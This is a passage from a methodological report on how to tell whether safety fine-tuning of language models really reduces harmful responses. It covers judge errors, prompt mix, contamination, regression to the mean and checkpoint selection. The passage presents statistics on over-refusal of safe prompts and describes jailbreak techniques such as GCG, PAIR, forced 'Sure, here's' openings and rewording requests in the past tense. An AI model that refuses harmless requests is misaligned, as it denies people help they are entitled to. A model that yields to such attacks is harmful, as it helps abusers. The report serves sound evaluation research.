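|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, ARC | 27.01% | 48.74% | 5.75% | 4.48% |
| Qwen 8B, ARC | 6.80% | 35.76% | 18.62% | 18.33% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8k | 27.01% | 8.46% | 6.94% | 6.59% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8k | 5.11% | 6.93% | 3.18% | 2.50% |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 6.80% | 5.71% | 9.74% | 6.57% |

SafeLoRA appears to prevent 43 to 44 points of harm in the first row, but less than two points when the same Qwen model was trained on GSM8k, where the target answers are worked solutions in full sentences. On Science10k, which also has longer answers, the figure was about six points. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that SafeLoRA reduced the loss of coherence on ARC and BoolQ. Much of the 44-point gap therefore probably came from the model writing sentences again, which the judge could label properly.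 This is an inference, since nobody relabelled the responses by hand. If it is right, a method that preserved coherence without improving safety could still appear to make the model much safer.

Coherence can't explain all of the reduction in harm, because SafeLoRA also reduced harm in both Llama models on datasets with longer answers, although with some loss of accuracy. On GSM8k, Llama 8B's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 68.5% with LoRA. The most accurate SafeLoRA model kept nearly all of that gain, but the least harmful one reached only 49.7%. Choosing a model for its low harm score also biases that score downward, because some of the lowest scores are low by luck. With Qwen 8B on Science10k, harm was higher with SafeLoRA than with plain LoRA.

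Fine-tuning could also lower the harm rate on one benchmark and raise it on another. After training on GSM8k, Llama 8B's harm rate was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of clearly malicious prompts. For models tested outside their training format, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside the harm rate or rewriting the safety prompts in that format.

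### Refusal, partial help and harmful compliance

A harmful-or-harmless label groups very different responses together, even when both models write clearly and the judge makes no mistakes. If a user asks what methods car thieves use, a model can refuse, give harmless partial help such as an overview of commonly known methods, or give instructions that someone could follow. A judge of harm should pass both the refusal and the overview, but a judge of compliance may count the overview with the instructions.

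As a result, the two kinds of judge can show opposite trends. For the smallest Llama model, Vishnubhotla and colleagues often found that the harm rate fell between the first and last epochs while the compliance rate rose. The model may have been answering more requests safely, although judge errors on a small model's less coherent text could also have contributed.

The opening words of a response don't reliably show which kind it is. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 8B refused the request about the murder evidence in its first sentence, then offered tips on disposing of clothing. This is harmful compliance with a refusal attached, the natural counterpart of the apologetic copies that misled Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* handles mixed responses by grading on five levels. The first is an outright refusal, and the second is an indirect refusal that engages with the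 request but avoids fulfilling it. The third, partial compliance with caveats, already counts as harmful. A small change in how much detail a model gives can therefore change whether its response counts as harmful.

OpenAI now trains for the middle category. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe response gets zero reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. In a controlled experiment, they trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The two were about equally safe on malicious prompts, but the safe-completion model's safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 for a bare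 refusal to 4 for a full answer. Comparing their harmful-response rates would show almost none of that difference in helpfulness.

### Refusing more of everything

A model that refuses every request has a harmful-response rate of zero. Refusing requests at random also lowers the rate. In the running example, a filter that randomly refused 58% of requests would cut the expected number of harmful responses from 12 to 5. The developer could report the same 58% reduction, even though the model would be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

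To detect this, a developer needs prompts that the model should answer. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts that change as few words as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word "kill" is right to refuse the second question but wrong to refuse the first. The random filter would refuse about 146 of the 250 safe prompts.

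They labelled each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A partial refusal might warn that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time.

| Model | Unsafe prompts: fully complied | Safe prompts: refused fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 0% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 0% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 64% | 1.6% |
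| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 3.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 8.4% |

The two versions of Llama 2 look equally safe on the unsafe prompts, but one refused safe prompts twice as often as the other, fully refusing 38% of them and partially refusing 21.6%. Mistral's safety prompt also increased needless refusals, but the model still fully answered four-fifths of the safe prompts while refusing nearly all the unsafe ones. Most of its improvement must therefore have come from distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones.

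These models are from 2023, and the prompts are short English questions, some of them contrived. Röttger and colleagues point out that XSTest can reveal a weakness but can't establish a general strength. Its 250 safe prompts are also few for detecting modest changes. With separate prompts for each model, detecting a rise in over-refusal from 3% to 6% would take about 745 safe prompts per model. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number needed, but finding no significant increase on 250 would still be weak evidence that over-refusal hadn't changed.

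Developers have begun to report unnecessary refusals alongside safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning a gain in either handling unsafe requests safely or avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones, without a loss in the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or attach excessive or judgmental caveats. This largely answers the worry that Astra simply refuses more. The grader's errors may still have differed between the two models, because using fewer caveats is a change of style. If the grader tended to treat caveats as a sign of safety, Astra's true improvement could be larger than measured.

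### Separating style from harm

The quickest check is to read the two models' responses to each discordant prompt side by side. The running example has 11 such prompts, so a person needs to read only 22 responses. Suppose the reader finds that three of the baseline model's nine flagged responses to these prompts were refusals that the judge had flagged because they repeated the request in detail. That leaves six prompts on which the fine-tuned model did better and two on which it did worse. The baseline's total count of harmful responses falls from 12 to 9, the reduction shrinks from 58% to 44%, and the exact McNemar p-value rises from 0.065 to 0.29. This check doesn't replace the random sample of unflagged responses.

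A developer can also test the judge directly, as Eiras and colleagues did, by changing the style of responses without changing their content. Another language model rewrites the baseline model's responses in the fine-tuned model's style, a person confirms that each rewrite is exactly as harmful as the original, and the judge labels both versions. If rewriting reduces the flags by about as much as fine-tuning did, style alone could explain the drop. Rewriting the fine-tuned model's responses in the baseline's style should then bring the flags back. Detecting a rise in the judge's specificity from 98% to 99% takes nearly 800 harmless responses, even if every label that changes goes from harmful to harmless. Harmful examples will be scarce, so some may have to come from a less safe version of the model.

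Scoring severity shows whether the remaining failures are as bad as the earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe responses on four levels, from negligible to high, by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, an older OpenAI model, were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. If both models had responded unsafely to 1% of prompts, 0.43% of o3's responses would have been of moderate or high severity, compared with 0.15% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These two models differ in much more than their safety training. In the controlled experiment, human reviewers rated 90% of responses safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower after safe-completion training.

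Accounting for severity can also reverse a conclusion. If all 12 of the baseline model's harmful responses in the running example contained vague advice, and the fine-tuned model's five contained working instructions, serious harm would have increased despite the 58% reduction in harmful responses. With only 17 flagged responses, a person can score the severity of all of them in less than an hour.

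## Does the choice of test prompts decide the result?

The checks so far assume a fixed list of test prompts, but changing the list can change the harmful-response rate as much as training does. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model responded harmfully to 0.36% of the standard test prompts across seven languages, but to 0.89% of the English ones. A developer who tested a baseline model in English and the fine-tuned model in all seven languages could report a 60% reduction even if the training had no effect.

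### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make comparing attack success rates meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that a difference between the two underlying probabilities would support the claim. *Measurement validity* means that each measured rate estimates its underlying probability, with prompts that represent the intended requests and a judge that applies the intended definition of harm.

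Their example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation, which samples responses under many different settings, had a reported success rate of 89%. The rate for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, was 31%. But the comparison used 392 responses per request for Generation Exploitation, from which a model picked the most harmful-looking one, and only one response per request for GCG. A request that draws a harmful response only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries, so the two success rates are not comparable.

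The same mistake is easy to make when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model has a 0.3% chance of responding harmfully to any prompt, and fine-tuning doesn't change this. To find more failures, a developer samples ten responses per prompt from the baseline model and counts a prompt as failed if any of them is harmful, which gives a failure rate of 3.0%. If the developer then samples only one response per prompt from the fine-tuned model, the failure rate is 0.3%, which looks like a 90% reduction.

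Applying the same rule to both models fixes this, but the rule must also suit the claim. Suppose a prompt counts as failed when any of ten responses is harmful. A model with a 3% chance of responding harmfully to every prompt then fails about 26% of prompts, while a model that always responds harmfully to the same 12 of 400 prompts, and never to the others, fails only 3%. The average rate of harmful responses suits a claim about ordinary use, and the share of prompts with at least one harmful response suits a claim about users who keep trying.

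A measurement can be invalid because the "harmful" prompts are not harmful. One large study of jailbreaks used 160 requests written to violate providers' policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. The requests included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. If ten of the running example's 400 prompts were harmless questions like these, and the judge counted any answer as harmful, a model that learned to refuse them would cut its measured rate by 2.5 percentage points purely through over-refusal.

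### A drop caused by the mix

An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in each category:

overall rate = Σ (category's share of prompts) × (rate in category).

Suppose a model responds harmfully to 10% of prompts about drugs and 1% of prompts about fraud. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 5.5%. If the developer adds fraud prompts until they make up 80% of the set, the overall rate falls by 49%, to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

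A change of mix can even hide a deterioration in every category:

| | Drugs | Fraud | Overall, 50/50 mix | Overall, 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 12% | 1.5% | 6.75% | 3.6% |

A developer who tested the baseline model on the 50/50 mix and the fine-tuned model on the 20/80 mix would report that the rate fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, even though it rises within each column.

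The remedy is to fix the category weights in advance and apply them to both models, regardless of how many prompts each category contains. Demographers call this direct standardization and use it to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations. Rates from live traffic should also be standardized, because users choose the prompts and their interests change.

The weights affect the size of the drop, so the developer needs a reason for choosing them. If fine-tuning halves the drug rate and leaves the fraud rate alone, the overall reduction is 45% with equal weights and 36% with 20/80. Weights that match how often users make each kind of harmful request support a claim about actual use. Equal weights are only a convention, but they are usable if the developer states them.

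Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when a heavily weighted category has few prompts. With 80 drug prompts and 320 fraud prompts, the equally weighted baseline rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 points with 200 of each. Reweighting can't help with a category that only one model was tested on, so the developer has to run the other model on it or leave it out of the comparison.

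### What one new category did to Anthropic's totals

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic revised its standard set of harmful requests. It added a category on illegal and controlled substances, split disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged two child-safety categories. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of the new set, compared with 98.53% for Sonnet 4.6 and 99.27% for Opus 4.6. These are separate models, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning.

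Opus 4.6 scored 99.64% on the earlier set. Comparing that figure with Mythos Preview's 97.84% would suggest a sixfold rise in harmful responses, while the two results in the newer card show a threefold rise. Anthropic doesn't explicitly mention rerunning the older models in the newer card, but it reports a failure rate below 5% for Opus 4.6 on illegal substances, a category that the earlier set lacked. Anthropic must therefore have tested Opus 4.6 on the new prompts.

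Anthropic also has a harder, English-only set, for which it generated new requests and rewrote them to sound less explicit. The set's categories, which don't include illegal substances, stayed the same, but the later run used 1,000 prompts per category instead of 5,000. The table gives harmful-response rates from the Mythos Preview card and the earlier cards for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Standard set, before revision | Standard set, after revision | Harder set, earlier run | Harder set, later run |
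|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.36% | 0.73% | 0.82% | 0.81% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.62% | 1.47% | 0.60% | 0.73% |
| Mythos Preview | – | 2.16% | – | 0.86% |

The revision doubled the rate for Opus 4.6 and more than doubled it for Sonnet 4.6. On the harder set, their rates changed by only 0.01 and 0.13 points.

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's lower score almost entirely to illegal substances, where the model failed more than 25% of the time. The earlier set covered 15 topics, so adding this one should have brought the total to 16. If each topic has an equal share of the prompts, illegal substances accounts for at least 1.25 points of the 1.43-point gap with Opus 4.6. On the harder set, the gap was 0.05 points. So Mythos Preview handled one topic much worse than Opus 4.6 and the rest about equally well, which the overall rates don't show.

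An improvement could also be concentrated in one topic. On the same assumption of equal shares, fine-tuning that cut Mythos Preview's failures on illegal substances from 25% to 5% would lower its overall rate from 2.16% to 0.91%. That 58% reduction, the same as in the running example, would come from only one of the 16 topics. In September, Anthropic found that the same topic explained most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

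Failure rates for each category let us compare models, but not categories. If a model fails on 25% of drug prompts and a much lower share of weapons prompts, the drug prompts may just have been harder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

### Small sets and undocumented subsets

Anthropic's standard set had 6,000 handwritten prompts at the time of Opus 4.6. Beyer and colleagues found that the public sets most researchers use typically have 100 to 500, and many studies test only part of a set. They list studies with 159, 100, 50 and 40 prompts, and in many cases the researchers explained their choice of prompts poorly or not at all.

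In the running example, a random subset of 40 prompts would miss all 11 discordant prompts about 31% of the time and so show no change. Another subset of 40 could contain the nine prompts that improved and none of the other failures, and the rate would then fall from 22.5% to zero. A reader who doesn't know how the developer picked the 40 prompts can't tell a lucky or selective choice from a real effect.

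Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small prompt sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model queries per prompt, which few university groups can afford for thousands of prompts. Fifty prompts were enough to show that one kind of attack nearly always works, and 100 carefully selected questions can approximate a model's score on a knowledge test with more than 15,000. These arguments are good when the effect is large or the score is near the middle of the range, but they don't help much with a fall from 3% to 1%, since 40 prompts would produce only about one failure at baseline. As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues suggest that each dataset include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

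### When the test prompts are in the training data

Suppose the running example's fine-tuning data included 200 of the 400 test prompts, each paired with a refusal. On those 200, harmful responses fall from seven to zero. On the other 200, both models give five harmful responses. The total falls from 12 to 5, and the improvement is real for these 400 prompts, because the fine-tuned model would refuse the memorized requests no matter who sent them. But the rate on requests outside the training data is 2.5% both before and after fine-tuning. Using the same test for both models is normally a safeguard, but it does not prevent this problem.

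JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful requests, overlaps with AdvBench, so a developer who trains on one and tests on the other may be reusing prompts without knowing it. Training can also teach a model to resist the particular form of attack a test uses. Many attacks work by pushing the model to begin its response with a phrase like "Sure, here's". Beyer and colleagues found that many of the safety-focused models they tested assigned such an opening an extremely low probability even when the request was a harmless one for a blog post about programming, probably because similar phrases appeared in their training data. Such a model can resist attacks that depend on the phrase but remain vulnerable to others. R2D2, a model trained to withstand the GCG attack, also held up fairly well against other attacks that aim for a set opening, but not against PAIR, in which a second language model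 keeps rewriting the request.

A developer who has the training data can search it for the test prompts and calculate the drop separately for prompts with and without a match. Otherwise, the best check is to test both models on new prompts written to the same specification after the training data was final. Both models need to be tested because the new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones. If the drop is large on the old prompts and much smaller on the new ones, overlap with the training data is a likely reason.

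This check needs more data than the original comparison because it compares two drops. With 400 old prompts and 400 new ones, each drop has a paired standard error of 0.83 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Even if the 1.75-point improvement vanished on the new prompts, a 1.75-point difference between the drops would not be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the check would need roughly 1,400 prompts in each set.

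Paraphrases are easier to produce. If the fine-tuned model refuses the original wording but complies when the same request is in the past tense or another language, it has probably learned to recognize the wording more than the danger. Both kinds of rewriting have worked as jailbreaks, which Beyer and colleagues partly blame on the rigid, repetitive prompts in existing datasets. Detecting a model that has learned to refuse only the topics in the test requires new requests on other topics, because a paraphrase keeps the original topic.

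A difference in the mix of prompts between two test sets can make it look as if a model has partly learned one of them. Opus 4.6's harmful-response rate was 0.36% on the standard set and 0.82% on the harder, reworded set. The harder set is in English, though, and the model's rate on the standard English prompts was 0.89%. The sets also differ slightly in their topics, but this comparison gives no sign that the original wording had made the model look safer.

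To keep training and test prompts from overlapping, Beyer and colleagues recommend splitting each dataset into fixed training and test portions and releasing new test prompts at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. Each release changes the test, so the developer has to rerun the baseline model.

### Claims as narrow as the prompts

A narrow prompt set is legitimate if the claim is equally narrow. Anthropic added its illegal-substances category partly to drive improvement on that topic, and a developer could reasonably fine-tune a model for the same purpose and test it on several hundred new drug-related requests. If harmful responses became less common, the developer could claim that improvement for single English requests about illegal drugs. To claim that the model is safer overall, the developer would also need to test other topics, longer conversations and other languages, especially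 since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that fine-tuning can lower the harm rate on one benchmark while raising it on another.

Narrow sets are also good at revealing problems. One confirmed harmful response shows that a model can fail, whatever the other prompts were. Anthropic kept using its standard set after recent models scored nearly perfectly on it, because the set could still expose a clear deterioration. But if a set contains only prompts on which the baseline model failed, even a claim limited to those prompts can be wrong because of regression to the mean.

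## What happens when prompts are chosen because the model failed on them?

Suppose a developer collects every prompt that drew a harmful response from the baseline model, fine-tunes the model and runs those prompts again. The failure rate on these prompts started at 100% because of how they were chosen, so it can't rise. Some of them failed only by chance, and the unchanged model would have handled them safely on a second try. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of cases selected for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again.

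### From Galton's seeds to blood pressure

The statistician Francis Galton first noticed the effect in seeds. Large seeds produced offspring smaller than themselves, and very small seeds produced larger ones. He then found the same pattern in the heights of 930 adult children of 205 couples (*Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, 1886). If a couple's average height was three inches above the population's, their children were on average only two inches above it.

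Galton attributed this to children also inheriting from more distant ancestors, whose average height dilutes the parents' contribution. But ancestry can't explain why, in his own data, the parents of unusually tall men were also closer to average height than their sons. *Errors of Measurement* (Bland, 2017) calls the phenomenon statistical, not genetic, and illustrates it with 185 students whose pulses were taken twice in one class. The average was about 73 beats per minute both times. Students whose first reading was near 60 averaged 66 on the second, and those whose second reading was near 60 had averaged 65 on the first.

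The same problem arises in medicine when doctors treat people because of a high reading. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions. The population as a whole didn't change, but the 285 people with high first readings were more than 2 mmHg lower on average the second time. A clinic that recalled only those 285 would miss the people whose pressure had gone from normal to high.

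The effect can be much larger. In *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Linden (2013) followed patients with three chronic diseases over two years without any special programme. Average costs fell from $20,000–27,000 to $7,000–10,000 for the fifth of patients with the highest initial costs, and rose from under $300 to $4,700–8,000 for the fifth with the lowest.

For normally distributed measurements, the standard formula amounts to

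expected fall = (1 − ρ) × (selected group's first average − overall average),

where ρ is the correlation between the two measurements. *Regression to the mean* is only a name for this pattern, though. *Scientific Misunderstanding* quotes an old complaint that saying scores changed "because of regression" is no more informative than saying they changed because they changed. For harmful responses we can say what produces the pattern: luck in the sampled responses and errors by the judge.

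### The failure rate on a second run

Suppose each prompt has its own probability p of drawing a harmful response, and responses are independent. A prompt fails the first run with probability p and fails both runs with probability p². Out of N prompts, about N × E[p] fail the first run and N × E[p²] fail both, where E means the average over all prompts. So among the prompts that failed once,

expected failure rate on a second run = E[p²] / E[p].

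Take a set of 2,000 prompts, of which 1,900 fail 0.5% of the time and 100 fail 40% of the time.

| Expected number of prompts | 1,900 easy prompts | 100 hard prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the first run | 9.5 | 40 | 49.5 |
| Fail both runs | 0.05 | 16 | 16.05 |
| Pass the first run, fail the second | 9.45 | 24 | 33.45 |

A developer who reruns the unchanged model on the roughly 50 failed prompts will get a failure rate of 16.05 / 49.5, or 32%, which looks like a 68% reduction from 100%. The expected number of failures on the full set is still 49.5, but about 33 of them are now on prompts that the developer didn't rerun, which correspond to Senn's missing patients.

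How far the failure rate falls on a second run depends on how unevenly the failures are spread across prompts. Of the three models with a 3% rate described earlier, the one that always fails on the same 12 prompts would fail on all of them again. The one with 30 prompts that each fail 40% of the time would fail 40% of the time on the second run. The one that fails 3% of the time on every prompt would drop from 100% to 3%.

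The medical formula gives the same answers, and it is exact for yes-or-no labels. ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts rather than luck in the responses. It is 31% in the worked example, so the expected fall is 0.69 × (100% − 2.5%), or about 68 points. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that in medical data, too, the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only a group selected on its first measurement.

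Real harmful responses can be about as concentrated as in this example. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a safety system prompt and sampled 25 responses to each of StrongREJECT's 313 requests. The judge flagged 46 of the 7,825 responses, or 0.6%, and all 46 came from six requests. If those six were equally likely to fail, each would do so about 31% of the time, close to the 32% above. If their failure rates differed, a request picked because it failed once would fail again more than 31% of the time on average.

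In the first five responses to each request, four requests accounted for all ten failures, a 50% failure rate on those four. Over the next 20 responses to each request, their rate regressed toward the mean, to at most 42.5%, even though the model hadn't changed. There were 36 failures in those later responses, at least two of them on other requests, so the four requests failed at most 34 times in 80.

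A list of failed prompts built from only a few responses per prompt also misses many prompts that the model sometimes fails on. On AIRBench, a set of 5,694 prompts, Qwen's overall failure rate was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% in a separate run with 150. But of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first run, 790 had at least one in the second.

### Sampling the baseline again

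Bland's remedy is to take two baseline measurements, using one to select the subjects and the other in the analysis. This takes little extra work with a language model. After choosing the prompts, the developer samples new responses from the baseline model and compares the fine-tuned model's responses with those. The chance variation that affected which prompts were selected doesn't affect the new responses, so their failure rate estimates the baseline's true failure rate on those prompts, with only ordinary sampling error.

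| Effect of fine-tuning on every prompt's failure probability | Fine-tuned model's rate on the list | Change from the selecting run (100%) | Change from a fresh baseline run (32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | −68% | 0% |
| Halved | 16% | −84% | −50% |
| Raised by half | 49% | −51% | +50% |

With the selecting run as the baseline, even a model that has become 50% more likely to fail appears to have halved its failures.

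With 50 prompts and one fresh response per prompt, the baseline rate has a standard error of about 6 points. Sampling ten responses per prompt reduces the standard error to 2 points and requires only 500 responses.

Many of the prompts will pass on the fresh run. Dropping them would repeat the original error of selecting prompts because the model failed on them. In the example, about 16 prompts fail both runs, and the unchanged model would fail on only 40% of them in a third run. Linden suggests reducing the bias by selecting on the average of several measurements. If the developer samples ten responses per prompt and keeps the prompts with at least five failures, the average failure rate on the list is 56% at selection and 40% afterward. The bias is much smaller, but a fresh baseline is still necessary.

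If the baseline is measured again, testing on a list of known failures can require far fewer responses. Detecting a drop in the harmful response rate from 32% to 16% on the list takes roughly 110 responses per model, compared with about 1,860 to detect a drop from 2.5% to 1.25% on the full set. But the result applies only to the prompts on the list.

### Each model has its own weak spots

Sampling new responses removes the effect of luck in the original ones, but the list still consists of prompts that one model tends to fail on. Suppose models A and B each always fail on 12 of 400 prompts and never on the others, and six of the failed prompts are the same for both. The models are equally safe overall. On a list of A's failures, A fails 100% of the time and B fails 50%, however often the developer reruns the prompts. On a list of B's failures, the result is reversed.

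Fine-tuning can produce a model like B, since even a different training seed changes which prompts fail. In the running example, the fine-tuned model failed on three of the baseline's 12 failed prompts. If the developer tested only those 12, they would report a 75% reduction instead of 58%, because they would miss the two prompts on which only the fine-tuned model failed. Rerunning the baseline at a temperature of zero would reproduce nearly all 12 failures and seem to confirm the larger figure.

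*STUDENTEVAL* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports how failures carry over from one model to another, though for programming and not safety. Beginning students wrote prompts for OpenAI's Codex, and the team later sampled 200 programs per prompt from other models. One of these, StarCoderBase, solved 8% of the tasks when given first-attempt prompts that had failed with Codex, and 65% when given those that had succeeded. Most of the failures persisted, so the prompts were usually the cause. But the success rate rose from 0% in the first group and fell from 100% in the second. Two of the 655 prompts in the failure groups worked more than 80% of the time with StarCoderBase, which Babe and colleagues attribute to bad luck on the student's try.

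To support a claim about overall safety, the developer needs prompts that were not chosen because the baseline failed on them. If the developer has only prompts chosen that way, a control group helps. Senn points out that treated and untreated patients regress to the mean equally, so comparing the two groups at the end of a trial is fair. Here the control is a copy of the baseline fine-tuned in the same way but without the safety examples.

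### Selecting the judge's mistakes

A list of flagged responses also includes false flags. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge's labels with one author's on 200 AIRBench responses, and the author agreed with 81% of the failures the judge flagged. About a fifth of the failures on a list built with that judge would therefore be false.

Random false flags make the regression stronger. In the worked example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag about 84 of the 2,000 prompts, and nearly half of those flags would be false. When the developer reruns the unchanged model on those 84 prompts, the flagged share falls to 18%, compared with 32% for a perfect judge. A fresh baseline run corrects for this because the judge makes random errors at the same rate on it.

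A fresh run doesn't remove false flags that recur. Suppose the judge makes no random errors but always wrongly flags the baseline model's refusals on 20 prompts, because those refusals repeat the request in detail. All 20 prompts join the list, which grows to about 70. On a fresh run, the judge flags the baseline model on 52% of them. If fine-tuning changes only the wording of refusals and this eliminates the 20 false flags, the rate falls to 23%, a 56% reduction with no change in harm. On the full set of 2,000 prompts, the same change in wording would lower the rate from 3.5% to 2.5%, a 29% reduction. Selection concentrates the judge's mistakes along with the model's, so a person should read the flagged responses before their prompts go on the list.

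### How OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks

OpenAI selects difficult cases for its main safety tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that recent models scored almost perfectly on the older standard set, which no longer showed small changes in safety. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, has longer conversations in several languages that represent real use but are harder. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes the same method.

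Choosing prompts because a model failed on them puts that model at a disadvantage. A later model can score higher on them just by having different weak spots, even if it fails equally often in ordinary use. Comparing two later models that supplied no cases avoids this problem. For example, OpenAI's test for gender stereotypes uses prompts on which GPT-4o-mini often gave biased responses. That would make GPT-4o-mini look bad, but it gives GPT-5.5 Instant no automatic advantage over GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's description of the Production Benchmarks doesn't identify the models that supplied the cases, so readers can't tell which comparisons the selection affects.

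OpenAI tests the latest versions of earlier models and warns that their scores may differ from those published at launch. This is much better than using the original failures as the baseline. But if OpenAI has updated an older model since launch, the comparison is with the updated version, which may no longer show some of the failures that put cases into the test.

Choosing prompts because the earlier model failed on them makes an apparent gain more likely but doesn't guarantee one. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories. A real decline in safety can outweigh the advantage that selection gives the newer model, and that advantage may have been small if few prompts were chosen because GPT-5.3 Instant failed on them.

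The jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra involve stronger selection. OpenAI used attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models and collected the resulting prompts into a fixed set. It describes the earlier models' lower scores on this set as expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data. This guards against Astra having learned the attacks in training, but not against selection if that attacker also targeted the earlier models. Astra also did better against attackers that adapt to each model, which is better evidence of an improvement because each model faces attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

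OpenAI also has a test that doesn't select prompts for failure. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI sampled uniformly from text-only ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 whose users allow OpenAI to use their data. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote new final responses. The test predicted about the same average level of violations for both models. The drawback is that failures are extremely rare without selection, with about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol.

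Results on prompts selected for past failures are easier to interpret alongside results on unselected prompts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant for factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, where we would expect some improvement from regression to the mean alone. The model also improved on a set chosen to represent fact-heavy conversations in general, and regression to the mean can't easily explain that.

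### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

The same bias arises when a developer selects models instead of prompts. Fine-tuning usually produces many candidates. The SafeLoRA comparison, for example, has four training settings with a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which makes 20 candidates. If the developer tests all 20 on the same prompts and reports the lowest harmful-response rate, that rate is low partly because of luck.

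Suppose fine-tuning has no effect, and all 20 checkpoints have the baseline's true rate of 3%. Each checkpoint then gives an average of 12 harmful responses on 400 prompts. If the counts vary independently, the lowest of the 20 counts is 6.1 on average, or 1.5%, and the developer can report that harmful responses fell by about half. In about 32% of such searches, at least one checkpoint gives five or fewer harmful responses, which matches or beats the fine-tuned model in the running example.

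Checkpoints from similar training tend to fail on the same prompts, which reduces the bias. If all 20 checkpoints have the same 30 weak prompts and fail on each one 40% of the time, the lowest count averages 7.1 instead of 6.1, and the chance that it is five or fewer falls to about 11%. Searching over more settings, judges or training methods increases the bias again.

Picking the checkpoint with the lowest rate is still sensible, since real differences between checkpoints also affect the scores. But it is a mistake to report the score that got it chosen. Testing the chosen checkpoint and the baseline on a separate set of prompts avoids this problem. In the example, the chosen checkpoint would average 12 harmful responses on 400 new prompts, the same as the baseline. Rerunning it on the original prompts would remove the luck in its responses, but not any advantage from happening to suit those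 prompts.

The final test stays unbiased only if the developer doesn't use it to choose a checkpoint. If the result is disappointing and the developer tries another checkpoint because of it, the test has influenced the choice, and the next candidate needs new prompts. Researchers who compare methods face the same problem. Broadwater and Broadwater compared 17 ways of predicting which prompts would fail later, all on the same outcomes. They had no record that they chose their main method before seeing those outcomes, so they treat the comparison between methods as exploratory.

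## When is a change larger than measurement error?

A patient who scores 60 on a depression questionnaire before therapy and 55 afterward may have improved, or may have answered a little differently on the second day. Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, has methods for telling these apart, and most of them also apply to language models. The model corresponds to the patient, fine-tuning to the therapy, test prompts to the questionnaire items, judges to the raters who score the answers, and repeated runs to the occasions on which the patient is tested.

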